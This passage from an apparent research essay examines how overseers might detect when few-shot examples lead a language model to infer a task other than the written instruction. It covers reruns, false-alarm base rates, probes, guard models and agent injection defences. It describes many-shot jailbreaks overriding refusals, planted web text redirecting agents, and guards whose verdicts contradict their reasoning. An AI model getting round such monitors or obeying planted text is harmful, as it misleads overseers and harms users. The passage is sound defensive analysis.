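| Query replaced by "The ramen was superb" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Swapping the labels shows whether the examples can overrule the instruction, even if the overseer has never thought of the film rule. But unlike the originals, the swapped examples contradict the instruction, so the model may handle the conflict in some new way. The ramen query, which follows the design of Si and colleagues, tests the original prompt unchanged, but someone has to suspect the film rule first. The overseer runs this query in a separate copy of the conversation, so they can find the problem before the model gets a real restaurant review wrong.

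One answer isn't enough if the model samples its output. Suppose the model answers 1 to the ramen query in 95% of runs when it has only the instruction, and in 68% when it also has the examples, as in the earlier mixture of rules. The overseer runs the query 20 times with the examples and raises an alarm if at least four answers are 0. By the binomial formula, this catches the mixture 92% of the time and raises a false alarm 1.6% of the time. Ten runs with an alarm at two or more zeros would catch it 88% of the time but raise a false alarm 8.6% of the time.

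Twenty runs take little compute when each answer is a single token, and the overseer can measure the 95% baseline once for each instruction. If the system reports the probability of each label, one run is enough. Repeated runs take much more compute when an agent works for an hour. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a system that limits this by rerunning the agent only when it is about to take a sensitive action that suspect text may have influenced. The rerun replaces that text with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found."

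For a many-shot jailbreak, the rerun needs only the final request, so it can be much shorter than the original prompt. If the model refuses the request alone but complies after 256 examples, something in the long prompt overcame the refusal. Kim's results with essays and mock Latin suggest adding a control with harmless text of the same length, to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of length.

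### When users mean the examples to win

A rerun that gives a different answer shows that the examples affected the output, but users include examples for that purpose. Google Cloud's developer guide *Include few-shot examples* recommends using them to control the format, phrasing and scope of responses, along with clear instructions. A user who writes "Summarise each ticket" above three one-line summaries in French almost certainly wants each summary to be one line in French. A model that writes them that way is behaving correctly, even though the task it inferred differs from the written instruction.

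When the examples contradict the instruction, the examples sometimes show the intended task. A company might reuse a prompt that says "Label the sentiment", replace the examples with ones that label the topic, and forget to update the instruction. A monitor that enforced the written instruction would break a working product.

This seems to me the most serious objection to the proposal, and better probes would not resolve it. Suppose that 1% of a million requests contain examples that deliberately change the instruction. A monitor that identified every inferred task correctly would still report 10,000 mismatches, all of them intended. Existing defences have a related problem. Gupta and Tembey cite a benchmark, AgentDyn, on which defences that had looked effective also blocked helpful instructions from outside sources.

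A mismatch is therefore a reason to look further, not proof of misconduct. The overseer can check whether the inferred task still satisfies the instruction. If the instruction asks for a summary and the examples are in French, a French summary satisfies it, because the examples only filled in a detail the instruction left open. Refunding a customer who asked about the exchange policy doesn't answer the question. The overseer should also check where the examples came from. A user may use examples to turn a sentiment task into a topic task, but a web page that the user asked the model to summarise has no authority to change the task.

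The check fails for the four reviews, because 1 and 0 are valid answers under both rules. In that case it is probably best to ask the user, "Should 'The ramen was superb' get a 1 or a 0?" The answer settles which task is authorised, and the system can then make that task clearer to the model. Besides the written instruction described earlier, Si and colleagues tried two other ways to clarify the task for text-davinci-002. Replacing 1 and 0 with meaningful labels worked about as well as the instruction. Adding a short explanation to each example worked better, raising accuracy on the less obvious feature to about 64%. The model was still wrong about a third of the time, so the system should repeat the ramen test after any such change.

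### A hundred bad cases in a million

Even a monitor that could tell intended mismatches from bad ones would probably have few bad ones to find. Suppose a service handles a million requests and the model infers a harmful task in 100 of them. The monitor catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest.

| | Requests | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful inferred task | 100 | 95 |
| Everything else | 999,900 | 9,999 |
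| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend about 840 hours finding 95 cases. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be real.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee that. A detector that scores 1% of harmless prompts above every attack and the rest below every attack has an AUC of 0.99, but it can't catch any attack without also flagging that 1%. A more useful test fixes a very low false-alarm rate and measures how many attacks the detector still catches. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that works roughly this way, and a set of harmless prompts full of words that tend to trigger detectors. For inferred tasks, the equivalent of that set would be a large set of prompts whose examples legitimately change the instruction.

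The usual remedy is to check everything with a method that needs little compute, then recheck the doubtful cases with one that needs more. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) combines both checks in one probe. The probe first computes the ordinary linear score. If the result is uncertain, it adds terms for pairs of activation values, then triples, up to groups of five. On Gemma 3 27B, this approach often matched the full probe while using only slightly more parameters on average than the linear one. But the full probe itself improved only slightly on the linear one. When classifying prompts as harmful or harmless, its F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) was 0.04 to 1.4 points higher across four models. The paper didn't test the probe on inferred tasks.

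Reruns could serve as the check that takes more compute. Running the ramen test on every request would take 20 million extra runs, but running it only on the 10,094 alarms would take about 202,000. If it performed as well as it did in the small case, roughly 250 alarms would remain, and about 88 of them, or a little over one in three, would be real cases. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because a user with unusual but legitimate examples could easily trigger both.

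The last check is often a guard model, a language model that reasons about a case and then gives a verdict. Such a model can conclude in its reasoning that a request is harmful and still label it safe. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) address this in *ConsisGuard* with function vectors. They make one vector from the attention heads that carry the reasoning and another from those that carry the verdict, then train the model to keep the relation between the two close to what it is when the verdict follows from the reasoning. Their 7-billion-parameter guard averaged an F1 score of 81.6 on five sets of prompts, compared with 80.8 for the best earlier guard. The vectors are used only in training, so an overseer using the guard sees its reasoning and verdict but cannot tell from the vectors whether the reasoning led to the verdict.

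### Who sets the authorised task

The first step may be easy when a single user makes a clear request, but a deployed assistant usually has instructions from several parties. The developer sets general limits, the company deploying it writes a system prompt, and the user adds a request and perhaps some examples. An example that is legitimate for the user may break the company's rules, so the monitor needs an order of priority among the instructions, which the model's activations can't provide.

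A monitor also has to account for how much the user has let other text decide. *ARGUS* (2026), another defence for agents, follows the principle that "context may resolve the task, but it cannot redefine the task". If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the invoice may supply the amount. In an example from He and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page's language can legitimately determine which of them gets the email, but an email to Carol would need some other justification.

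Knowing the type of task is not enough. A transfer prompted by an attacker is still a payment, so ARGUS also checks which evidence led the agent to make that particular transfer. *AgentSentry* (2026) makes the more general point that the same action can properly continue the user's request in one run and result from planted text in another.

Some requests give the overseer no specific task to compare against. If the user says "Complete the to-do list in this file", anyone who can edit the file can add tasks, and all of them are authorised. He and colleagues excluded such cases from their tests. A prompt that contains only examples is similar, because the user has let the demonstrations define the whole task. The overseer can still apply general limits, such as a ban on harmful advice, but has no narrower task to check the model against.

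Written instructions can also be wrong. In Shao's customer service case, the unwanted refunds met the prompt's definition of success. Before the first refund, someone at the company would have to think of the rule that customers should get refunds only when they are due them, and write it down separately.

### Privacy

Demonstrations are often real data. A company that wants a model to sort complaints will probably paste in actual complaints, perhaps with names and account details. With the false-alarm rate above, reviewers would open almost 10,000 harmless requests to find 95 harmful ones. Each alarm would also include a description of what the user was trying to do, which may be more sensitive than the data itself, for example if the task is to sort job applicants by their medical history.

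Reading activations instead of text protects users' privacy only to a limited extent. The program that computes a probe's score can discard the activations at once, but stored activations can reveal the prompt, since Karvonen and colleagues train their oracles partly to predict the words around an activation. Reruns make more copies of the data and may send them elsewhere. In its main experiments, AttriGuard used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite the outside text, even when the agent ran on Gemini or Llama. In a real deployment, that setup would send the user's emails to another company. Small open models did the rewriting about as well in tests by He and colleagues, and using one would let a deployer keep the text on its own machines.
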